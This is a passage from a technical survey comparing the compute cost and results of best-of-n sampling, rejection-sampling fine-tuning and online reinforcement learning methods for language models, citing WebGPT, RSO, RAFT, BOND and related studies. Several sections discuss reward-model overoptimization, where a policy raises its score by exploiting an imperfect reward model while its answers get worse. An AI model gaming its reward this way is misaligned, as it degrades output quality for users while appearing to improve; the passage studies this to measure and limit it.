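*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning in an early OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people searching the web, quoting passages and writing answers. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers then trained reward models on about 16,000 human comparisons between answers, and tried both PPO and best-of-n.

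For the 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO model's answers over the same baseline 58% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these are gains of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much. Using PPO before best-of-n added little. The best system therefore combined imitation with best-of-64, and people preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

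The comparison was far from compute-matched, since best-of-64 made 64 attempts at each question and the PPO model made one. In the same paper, doubling the number of parameters in the policy raised its reward score by roughly 0.09 points. At that rate, PPO improved the score about as much as making the model 12 times larger would, without increasing the compute needed for an answer. A model 64 times larger would take about as much compute as 64 attempts, but would gain only about 0.54 points, less than best-of-64. The trend with model size was noisy, so these estimates are rough, but they support Nakano and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning is useful when compute for answering queries is limited.

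Best-of-n also had some advantages that it wouldn't have in every setting. With 64 attempts, the system could visit many more websites and then judge which had been useful. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n policies, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. Reinforcement learning also needed tuning. When the researchers combined the two methods, PPO made the answers less varied, which gave best-of-n less to choose from. Carefully tuning the imitation model also closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and PPO.

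The researchers then looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute per question between a larger model and more attempts. They recommended some sampling, but not too much, and chose these three systems from the estimated compute-efficient frontier:

| Parameters in the policy and in the reward model | Compute-efficient *n* |
|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 |
| 13 billion | 16 |
| 175 billion | 64 |

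Compute per question rises about 3,700 times from the smallest system to the largest, mostly because the model is 230 times larger, while the number of attempts rises by a factor of 16. Extra attempts can still help more than extra parameters. Sixteen attempts by the 13-billion-parameter model take about 1.2 times as much compute as one attempt by the 175-billion-parameter model, ignoring scoring. If the smaller model with *n* = 16 was on the frontier, it must have scored higher than a single attempt by the larger one. The analysis covered only imitation models with best-of-n, so it doesn't show how PPO would have compared.

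### Reward, KL divergence and compute

Researchers often compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. The usual formula for best-of-n is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula for the KL divergence comes from replacing each answer's reward with its rank *u* among all the answers the policy could give to the prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the highest of *n* independent ranks has the probability density *nu*^(*n*−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the answers that best-of-n returns. Log *u* averages −1/*n* over those answers, so the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For *n* = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. For *n* = 64, it is 3.2 nats, while OpenAI stopped training the largest PPO model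 in *WebGPT* at about 12 nats. Best-of-64 gained more than twice as much as PPO with about a quarter of the KL divergence.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this difference systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Overoptimization occurs when a policy keeps raising its score from an imperfect reward model while its answers get worse. Human judges would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

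With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Two different curves fitted the results, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficients *α* and *β* depend on the proxy, and *β* determines how much overoptimization lowers the score. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so they could withstand more optimization. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance.

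Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with *n* up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results accurately. Sampling on this scale is practical only for research. With a reward model the same size as the policy, each prompt would take 120,000 passes, so the compute used by the online DPO run in the worked example would be enough for six prompts.

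The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), but much smaller values of *n* can get most of the benefit. For illustration, suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, while best-of-16 already gains 0.99 and best-of-64 gains 1.15. Going from 16 answers to 1,400 adds only the last fifth of the gain and takes about 88 times as much compute.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Best-of-n only chooses among answers from the starting policy, so it stays close to that policy. PPO starts each update from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when gold scores were plotted against proxy scores rather than KL divergence.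 At first, PPO needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher than that of best-of-n.

The researchers advised against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimized a policy. Some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting the reward, while small, well-chosen changes can affect its behaviour a lot. Tang and colleagues later held KL divergence equal for online and offline IPO.

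KL divergence is also a poor measure of compute. If it grows with the square of the number of PPO steps, doubling its square root, *d*, takes about twice as much training. For best-of-n, doubling *d* from its value at *n* = 16 means generating about 4,200 answers, or about 260 times as much compute for every query. Best-of-n looks efficient on a plot of reward against KL divergence because it needs little KL divergence, but the plot doesn't show that each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers.

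The higher peak for PPO seems to conflict with *WebGPT*, where best-of-64 did better. The two studies used different judges, and the PPO model in *WebGPT* may not have reached its best possible result. Gao and colleagues used mostly default PPO settings, so their result may not be the best PPO can do either. Neither study compared the methods at equal total compute.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula is only an upper bound. The derivation above treats rank as continuous, so it ignores the chance of drawing the same answer twice. Suppose a model can give only two answers, one good and one bad, with equal probability. Best-of-16 almost always returns the good one, so the true KL divergence is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula keeps growing with *n*, but the true value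 never exceeds log 2.

The formula is usually accurate for long answers. If no answer has a probability above *δ*, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)*δ*, or 480*δ* for *n* = 16, which is tiny when a reply can be phrased in many ways. The error can be much larger for a question like "What is the capital of France?", which the model answers in nearly the same way every time. The true KL divergence never exceeds the formula's value, so correcting the error can only strengthen the finding that best-of-n has a lower KL divergence than PPO.

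### When more answers make the result worse

Beirami and colleagues also prove that best-of-n beats a single answer from the starting policy at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward model that picks the answer. For *n* = 64 the limit is 98.5%, and the actual rate is close to it when answers rarely repeat. The people who judged *WebGPT* preferred best-of-64 to a single answer only 68% of the time. Part of the gap arises because people disagree (two labellers agreed on only 73% of comparisons), but the reward model also makes mistakes.

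A riddle that Gao and colleagues used shows how these mistakes can affect best-of-n. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water, and the proxy reward model had only 12 million parameters. With ten answers, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it returned a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000, it returned a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many questions.

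Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the fall mathematically. They measure how far the true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constant factors, and provided *n* is large enough, they show that the shortfall is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

*R*_max is the highest possible reward, and *ε*² is the reward model's average squared error on answers from the starting policy. *C* measures coverage, and is small if the starting policy gives the comparison policy's answers fairly often. As *n* grows, the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, which lowers the first term, but also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates, which raises the second.

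Even rare reward-model errors matter when *n* is large, because best-of-n selects the answer with the highest score. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to one bad answer in every 1,000 and is otherwise accurate. Its average error is small, and a sample of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing an overrated one. With 1,000 answers, the chance is 63%.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss from the second term occurs, so it isn't just a weakness of the proof. The best *n* depends on the reward model's accuracy and on how well the starting policy covers good answers. Both vary by prompt and are usually unknown. A team that increases *n* without checking the results may therefore use more compute to get worse answers.

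InferenceTimePessimism is a method that separates the amount of sampling from the strength of optimization. It uses a sample of answers to calculate a reward threshold, then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability that rises with how far its reward is above the threshold, so it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring answer. In theory, sampling beyond a certain point can't lower its guaranteed performance. The number of samples it needs to reach the best guarantee grows with 1/*ε*, compared with 1/*ε*^(2/3) for the best setting of ordinary best-of-n.

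In the experiments, Huang and colleagues allowed both methods up to 8,192 answers per question. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder problem set.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
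| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse on GSM8K with 8,192 answers than with one. InferenceTimePessimism avoided this loss, but most of its other differences from best-of-n were within the margin of error. The researchers chose the best setting for InferenceTimePessimism but kept best-of-n at 8,192 answers, so a smaller *n* might have closed some of the gap. The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of method, and the largest reward model wasn't the best on MATH.

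### Stopping early

To keep the benefit of best-of-n with less compute per query, a team can train the policy to imitate best-of-n's choices or avoid generating unnecessary answers. The simplest way to avoid unnecessary answers is to generate one at a time and stop when the reward passes a threshold. Beirami and colleagues calculate the resulting win rate and KL divergence. If one answer in 16 passes the threshold, the method generates 16 answers on average, as many as best-of-16. Its win rate against a single answer is 96.9%, compared with at most 94.1% for best-of-16, but its KL divergence is 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. Stopping at a threshold therefore gives more reward than best-of-n for the same compute, but less for the same KL divergence.

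The difficulty is choosing the threshold, because reward models use very different ranges of scores for different prompts. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a version of Pandora's box, a classic problem in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best one. If the distribution of rewards is known, the best threshold *τ* satisfies

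$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; v - \tau)\big] = c$$

where *v* is the reward of the next answer and *c* is the cost of generating it. At this threshold, the expected improvement from one more answer exactly pays for that answer. Suppose the rewards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and an answer costs 1/16. The threshold is then log 16, or 2.77. One answer in 16 passes it, so the method again generates 16 on average.

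In practice, the distribution is unknown and the method has to estimate it from the answers so far. Kalayci and colleagues rescale the rewards for each prompt, start with a cautious, high estimate of the threshold, and adjust it as more rewards come in. On two sets of prompts, their method got the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with 15–35% fewer answers. The same saving at *n* = 16 would help best-of-n moderately, raising the break-even point for the online DPO run from 23,000 queries to between 27,000 and 36,000.

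Generating answers one at a time also makes the user wait longer than generating them all together. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) addresses this by penalizing generation and waiting separately. Its results come from simulations with rewards calculated in advance, so they don't show how the method would perform on a busy server.

Sun and colleagues instead save compute within each answer. Their method, speculative rejection, starts many answers at once and scores them before they are complete. When the chip is about to run out of memory, the method drops a fixed share of the answers with the lowest scores and continues with the rest. This works because partial scores predict final scores fairly well. In one example with 1,000 answers, a perfectly chosen cutoff would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still kept the best answer. If the compute used for scoring fell in proportion,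 that saving would move the break-even point at *n* = 1,000 from 360 queries to about 2,500. This estimate is optimistic because nobody can know the perfect cutoff in advance.

With Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models, best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on a single GPU. Sun and colleagues measured GPU time rather than FLOPs, and much of the speedup comes from using memory and arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Their software was also built for efficient generation, while the best-of-n baseline used a standard library function, so some of the difference may come from the implementations.

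To measure quality, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers with those from best-of-120, which fits on one chip. Averaged over three models, best-of-3,840 won 62.9% of these comparisons and speculative rejection won 66.2%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only one of the three already tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 53.4% and 55.5%, so generating 32 times as many answers gave only a slight improvement.

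## Fine-tuning on filtered samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning runs best-of-*n* once, while preparing training data, so each later query takes one generation instead of *n*.

With the 8-billion-parameter models of the worked example, best-of-16 takes 31 more passes per query than a trained policy. Fine-tuning with *n* = 16 takes 35 forward units per prompt, or 2.1 million passes for 60,000 prompts. If the trained policy is as good as best-of-16, it saves as much compute as the fine-tuning used after about 68,000 queries. This number changes little with *n*, because both procedures generate and score *n* answers per prompt. It is 94,000 for *n* = 4 and 62,000 for *n* = 64. Fine-tuning therefore saves compute once the system has answered somewhat more queries than it had training prompts.

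The best-known version is RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which repeats the cycle with the updated policy. *RAFT* (2023) describes this as learning from one best-of-*n* policy after another. Generation and training are separate steps, so the models don't all have to be in memory together, and developers can inspect the filtered answers for signs that the policy is exploiting the reward model. RAFT is a filtering method, but it is also online or semi-online, depending on how often the updated policy generates new answers. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) presents it as an alternative to traditional reinforcement learning, while other researchers consider it the simplest form of reinforcement learning.

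### What a larger *n* buys

One pass takes 2*n* units to generate and score the answers and 3 to train on the chosen ones. The table shows how the sampling share grows with *n*, along with two measures of how good the chosen answer is. The chosen answer's average rank is *n*/(*n* + 1), where 0 is the worst answer the policy could give and 1 is the best. The last column assumes that the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed.

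| *n* | Forward units | Share for generating and scoring | Average rank of the chosen answer | Expected reward, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 57% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 11 | 73% | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 19 | 84% | 0.89 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 35 | 91% | 0.94 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 67 | 96% | 0.97 | 2.07 |
| 64 | 131 | 98% | 0.98 | 2.34 |

Going from 2 answers to 4 raises the reward by 0.47 standard deviations and uses 4 more units. Going from 32 to 64 raises it by 0.27 and uses 64 more, which is about 1/27 as much reward per unit. These gains are in the reward model's scores for the chosen answers. The trained policy imitates those answers imperfectly, and a large *n* makes it more likely that the reward model scores the chosen answer too highly.

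Training for more passes on the chosen answers lowers the share of compute spent on sampling. With *n* = 16, that share falls from 91% with one pass to 68% with five.

### RSO: 64 samples cut to eight

Filtering can also supply pairs for DPO. In theory, DPO estimates the best possible policy, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that the training pairs should come from that policy too. Nobody can sample from it before training has found it, so their method, RSO, approximates it by filtering. The starting policy generates 64 answers to a prompt, and the method accepts each with probability

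$$e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

where *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward and *r*_max is the highest reward among the answers not yet accepted. With *β* = 0.5, the setting that worked best, the top answer always gets through, an answer half a point below it has a 37% chance, and one two points below has a 2% chance. As *β* approaches zero, the method simply keeps the highest-scoring answers. It stops at eight answers and pairs them up. The reward model labels the four pairs, and the policy trains on them with the DPO loss.

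Liu and colleagues give formulas for the number of model calls each method needs per prompt. For RSO with these settings, the formulas give 64 generations and 67 comparisons by the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe the extra computation as minor and report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of the total training time.

In FLOPs, one comparison takes about 29 forward units, because the reward model had 11 billion parameters to the policy's 770 million and processes two answers per comparison. The table counts one training pass per prompt. PaLM 2-L, a larger language model, determined the win rates by comparing summaries of Reddit posts with the reference summaries.

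| Training data for DPO | Generation | Ranking | Training | Total units | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human-labelled pair | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 67.7% |
| 8 unfiltered samples | 8 | 114 | 32 | 154 | 68.5% or 69.0% |
| 64 unfiltered samples | 64 | 914 | 256 | 1,234 | 68.8% |
| RSO, 64 samples cut to 8 | 64 | 1,914 | 32 | 2,010 | 71.9% |

(The paper gives two win rates for what appears to be the same run with eight unfiltered samples.)

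Sampling and ranking take 98% of RSO's compute for one training pass over the pairs. That share would fall below 10% only after more than 500 passes. The count understates RSO's compute because it leaves out the prompts, which the reward model must process again in every comparison. The 10% figure can still be right for elapsed time, because a team can spread the sampling over many machines and the reward model generates only one token per comparison. Most of the difference comes from the size of the reward model. If it had been the same size as the policy, sampling and ranking would have taken 198 units, still 86% of the compute for one pass.

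RSO used 13 times as much compute as training on eight unfiltered samples and scored about 3 points higher. On Anthropic's dialogues, most of the improvement came from the unfiltered samples, which raised the win rate from 24.0% to 39.6%, while RSO reached 41.0%. Human raters valued the filtering more. Asked to choose the best of three summaries, they picked RSO's 48% of the time, offline DPO's 21% and the unfiltered version's 10%. For dialogues, the figures were 31%, 15% and 22%.

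RSO also did better than training on all 64 samples, although it trained on an eighth as many pairs. With a single training pass, RSO uses more compute because of the ranking step. After about five passes it uses less in total, because each pass covers 8 answers instead of 64.

The same study included a single round of RAFT, which trained only on the best sample. Its win rate on summaries was 53.8%, compared with 67.7% for offline DPO. On dialogues, its win rate was about the same as DPO's (25.0% against 24.0%). If it also sampled 64 answers, it used more than 200 times as much compute as one pass of offline DPO.

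### RAFT and RLOO with equal samples

RAFT looks much better when it runs repeatedly. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared it with RLOO, an online method in the REINFORCE family. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, changes an answer's probability according to how far its reward is above or below a baseline. In RLOO, the policy generates *k* answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other *k* − 1.

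The four answers in the GRPO example have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. RLOO compares the best answer with the average of the other three, 0.37, which gives it an advantage of 0.53. GRPO gives it 0.4 before any division by the spread. The two advantages always differ by a factor of *k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of answers, so RLOO is close to GRPO without that division. RLOO trains on all four answers, while RAFT trains only on the one that scored 0.9.

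The researchers trained Pythia-6.9B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, and Llama-7B on the dialogues. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs on 1,000 test prompts with human-written summaries or the dataset's preferred replies. The forward units in the table apply when each prompt gets one set of answers, the reward model is as large as the policy, and both methods use the reference model to subtract a KL penalty from the reward.

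| | Forward units | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogues, Pythia | Dialogues, Llama | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, *k* = 2 | 9 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 56.1% |
| RLOO, *k* = 2 | 12 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 61.3% |
| RAFT, *k* = 4 | 15 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 59.5% |
| RLOO, *k* = 4 | 24 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 61.9% |
| Offline DPO | 8 | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 55.8% |

RLOO won all six comparisons with the same number of samples. With 1,000 test prompts, gaps of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance, so only two of the six wins are convincing on their own.

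Drawing the same number of samples does not equalize training, however. RLOO trains on every answer, so it uses a third more compute than RAFT at *k* = 2 and 60% more at *k* = 4. If RAFT ranks the answers by reward alone and skips the reference model, its totals fall to 7 units at *k* = 2 and 11 at *k* = 4, and the gap widens.

The comparison between RLOO with two answers and RAFT with four is much closer to compute-matched. RLOO uses 12 units and RAFT uses 15 (or 11 without the reference model). Ahmadian and colleagues emphasize this comparison because RLOO generates half as many answers. RLOO was ahead by 1.0 points on summaries and 5.5 on Pythia's dialogues, but behind by 1.1 on Llama's. Its average lead of 1.8 points comes almost entirely from Pythia's dialogues. This is still evidence for RLOO, but it is weaker than the paper's claim of consistently better results implies.

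RAFT with four answers beat offline DPO in all three tests, including summarization. In the RSO study, a single round of fine-tuning on filtered samples had done badly against DPO on that task. Refreshing the samples is a plausible explanation for the difference, although the studies also used different models, judges and numbers of samples.

RAFT depends more than RLOO on accurate ranking. When random noise was added to the rewards, both methods reached lower rewards, but RAFT's fell far more once the noise was large. If noise ranks the wrong answer first, RAFT trains only on that answer, at full weight. RLOO still trains on the better answers and gives each a weight that depends on its reward. RAFT was also more sensitive to a strong KL penalty, under which it reached a lower reward and still drifted further from the reference model.

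### Training only on correct answers in mathematics

Filtering should work better in mathematics, where automatically checking answers removes most of the ranking errors. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained two models on NuminaMath problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. In each iteration, the policy generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems. GRPO trained on all the answers, while RAFT trained only on the correct ones.

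The researchers also tested RAFT++, which corrects for stale answers. Each iteration updates the policy more than once on the same batch, so after the first update the policy differs from the one that generated the answers. RAFT++ weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was generated, and clips that ratio, as PPO does. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, with 16 answers per problem.

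| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on the larger model and 0.8 points behind on the smaller one. The researchers searched for the best settings for every method, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the ranking.

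RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed down and GRPO overtook it. By then, the entropy of RAFT++'s answers had dropped sharply, and the policy rarely produced alternatives to its most probable solutions. Training on wrong answers as well, as GRPO does, seems to prevent this, because lowering their probability leaves more for alternatives. Loosening the clipping limit on increases in token probability kept the entropy higher and improved RAFT++ late in training.

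Xiong and colleagues don't report compute, but it is easy to count if neither method uses a reference model. For each problem, GRPO takes 16 units, 4 to generate the answers and 12 to train on them. RAFT++ takes 7 units when a quarter of the answers are correct, 10 when half are, and 13 when three quarters are. Early in training, RAFT++ therefore used less compute per iteration than GRPO while also learning more. Both advantages shrink as the policy improves, because it produces more correct answers to train on and has less to learn from them. Extra iterations to match GRPO's total compute would probably not have helped RAFT++ much, because it had already levelled off.

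GRPO does some filtering of its own, since the policy learns nothing from a problem if all four answers are wrong, whereas plain REINFORCE lowers the probability of all four. Removing these problems from REINFORCE brought the largest improvement among the changes tested. The researchers conclude that this filtering explains most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE, but their own experiments make this doubtful. Subtracting the group's average from each reward also removes the effect of all-wrong problems, yet REINFORCE with only that change didn't improve. Removing both the all-wrong and the all-correct problems worked about as well as GRPO, with averages of 56.4% and 28.5%.

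### Reaching best-of-*n* in small steps

Repeated rounds with a small *n* can replace one round with a large *n*. If a policy imitates best-of-2 perfectly, then best-of-2 from the new policy is the same as best-of-4 from the original. Ten such rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024. They take 70 units of compute, at 7 per round, while a single round with *n* = 1,024 takes 2,051. The saving is small for best-of-16, where four rounds take 28 units and a single round takes 35.

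Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, turned this idea into a training method. They measure how far the policy *π* is from the best-of-*n* policy *π*_BoN with a weighted sum of two KL divergences:

$$(1-w)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}\,\|\,\pi\big] + w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}\big]$$

The left-hand term is large when the policy rarely gives answers that best-of-*n* often returns. Minimizing it is the same as supervised training on the chosen answers, so with *w* = 0 the method is ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The right-hand term is large when the policy gives answers that best-of-*n* rarely returns. Minimizing it works like reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of an answer's rank as the reward. In tests on news summaries with *n* = 8, weighting the terms equally reduced both divergences, while supervised imitation alone produced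 clearly lower-ranked answers.

Estimating ranks took 16 samples per prompt in those tests. The practical version, J-BOND, uses three samples, one from the current policy and two from an anchor, which is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the policy. J-BOND trains the policy to imitate the better anchor answer. The policy's own answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and zero otherwise. An answer of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4, which equals log 0.5, the logarithm of its rank.

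Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with a REINFORCE baseline that used two samples per prompt, on a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters. J-BOND reached a higher reward for the same KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. They call generation the main bottleneck of online training, and J-BOND generates 50% more answers than this baseline. The difference in FLOPs is smaller. If *ρ* is the size of the reward model relative to the policy, J-BOND takes 10 + 3*ρ* units of compute per prompt and REINFORCE takes 10 + 2*ρ*, or 13 and 12 when the models are the same size. J-BOND doesn't train on one of its anchor answers, which offsets the compute used to generate it. It also needs no search over penalty strengths, which could save several runs.

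Small steps still carry the danger of a large *n*. The equivalent *n* doubles with each perfect round, so the reward model's errors can come to dominate even if no single step looks extreme.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, call repeated BOND "prohibitively expensive" and propose a cheaper substitute. They prove that repeated best-of-*n* leads to the solution of a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce answers that beat the other's. WIND solves a closely related game that is easier to optimize. After each round, it trains the policy to bring an answer's score before normalization, *φ_θ*, close to a target:

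$$\left(\phi_\theta(y \mid x) - \frac{\phi_t(y \mid x) + \beta\eta\,\phi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \eta\,P(y \succ y')}{1+\beta\eta}\right)^2$$

Here *φ_t* and *φ*_ref are the scores from the current policy and the reference model, *η* is the step size, and *β* sets how strongly the policy is pulled towards the reference model. The equation omits a term that depends only on the prompt. *P* is 1 if answer *y* beats a second answer *y′*, 0 if it loses and ½ if they tie. A single comparison is a noisy measure of an answer, but minimizing the squared error recovers the average over all the answers it could be compared with, so two samples per prompt are enough. SPPO, a similar method, compares several answers to each prompt with one another.

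The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. After the last round, WIND scored 77.2% on GSM8K, compared with 76.1% for a variant of J-BOND and 74.9% for SPPO. WIND's lead over the J-BOND variant is within the margin of error for a test of about 1,300 questions. On MT-Bench, a chat test graded out of 10 by GPT-4, WIND scored 8.20, the J-BOND variant 7.78 and SPPO 7.91. SPPO did best on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

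Yang and colleagues report that WIND also took less computation, mostly because it samples more efficiently. The saving over J-BOND can't be dramatic, since WIND uses 9 units to J-BOND's 13. WIND generates two answers (2 units), has both judged (2), computes two sets of scores for one of them (2) and trains on it (3). The criticism that the computation is prohibitive applies much better to the version with 16 samples.

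### When discarding answers pays

Generating an answer takes a third as much compute as training on it, so discarding answers is less wasteful than it looks. A method that generates, scores and trains on every answer, without a reference model, takes 4 + *ρ* units per answer. A method that keeps one answer in *n* takes *n*(1 + *ρ*) + 3 units for each answer it trains on. Filtering therefore saves compute only if the chosen answer improves the policy by more than

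$$\frac{n(1+\rho)+3}{4+\rho}$$

times as much as an average answer does. With a reward model of the policy's size, the threshold is 2.2 for *n* = 4 and 7 for *n* = 16. With an automatic check it is 1.75 for *n* = 4. If half the answers are correct and the method keeps all of those, the threshold is only 1.25, which RAFT++ evidently passed in its early iterations. In hours, filtering has to clear a higher bar. If a FLOP of generation takes five times as long as any other, the threshold for *n* = 4 with a reward model rises from 2.2 to 3.

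Discarding answers is clearly right when they provide no training signal, as when every answer in a GRPO group gets the same reward. This happened for about half the problems in the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues. At that rate, leaving these groups out of training cuts GRPO's compute from 16 units per problem to 10, the same as RAFT++ when half its answers are correct. RAFT++ then has no compute advantage over GRPO, which still trains on the wrong answers that help it late in training.

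Large values of *n* are hardest to justify when the reward model is much bigger than the policy, because training is then a negligible part of the total compute and the threshold approaches *n*. Using a smaller reward model may be a better way to save compute than drawing fewer samples. In the RSO experiment, a reward model with 770 million parameters would have cut the total for one pass from 2,010 units to 230, though Liu and colleagues didn't test how well a model of that size would rank the answers.

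## Online training with generation and learning run in parallel

An online run normally alternates between generating a batch of answers and training the policy on them. This synchronous training leaves processors idle whenever one job has to wait for the other. In asynchronous training, some processors train on one batch while others generate the next, using a slightly outdated copy of the policy. Each answer still takes the same arithmetic to generate, score and train on, so asynchronous training saves time but no FLOPs. Its drawback is that the answers are stale, as in semi-online DPO. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes asynchronous training as the standard way to scale up reinforcement learning for language models.

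### Why processors wait

The answers in a batch differ in length, and a synchronous run can't train on them until the longest is finished. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports one batch from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which half the answers finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123. For three quarters of that time, at most 1% of the answers were still in progress. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the first GPU to finish its answers then sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

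Generation takes up much of a synchronous run, but measurements of its share vary widely. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, which describes the ROLL Flash training system, put it at over 70% of training time, citing earlier work. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49% for an ordinary workload and 58% for one with long chains of reasoning. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share rises with answer length. In *History Rhymes*, it was 84% for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% at the same 16,000-token limit, so the share also depends on factors other than length.

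A large share for generation isn't wasted time in itself. If every processor stayed busy in both phases, running the phases side by side would gain nothing, because the same machines would have the same work to do. Lu and colleagues make this precise with upper bounds on the time per update:

$$T_{\text{sync}} \le \frac{B}{K}\,(\mu_{\text{gen}} + E\mu_{\text{train}}) + L_{\text{gen}}, \qquad T_{\text{async}} \le \frac{B}{K}\,(\mu_{\text{gen}} + E\mu_{\text{train}}) + \frac{L_{\text{gen}}}{\alpha+1}$$

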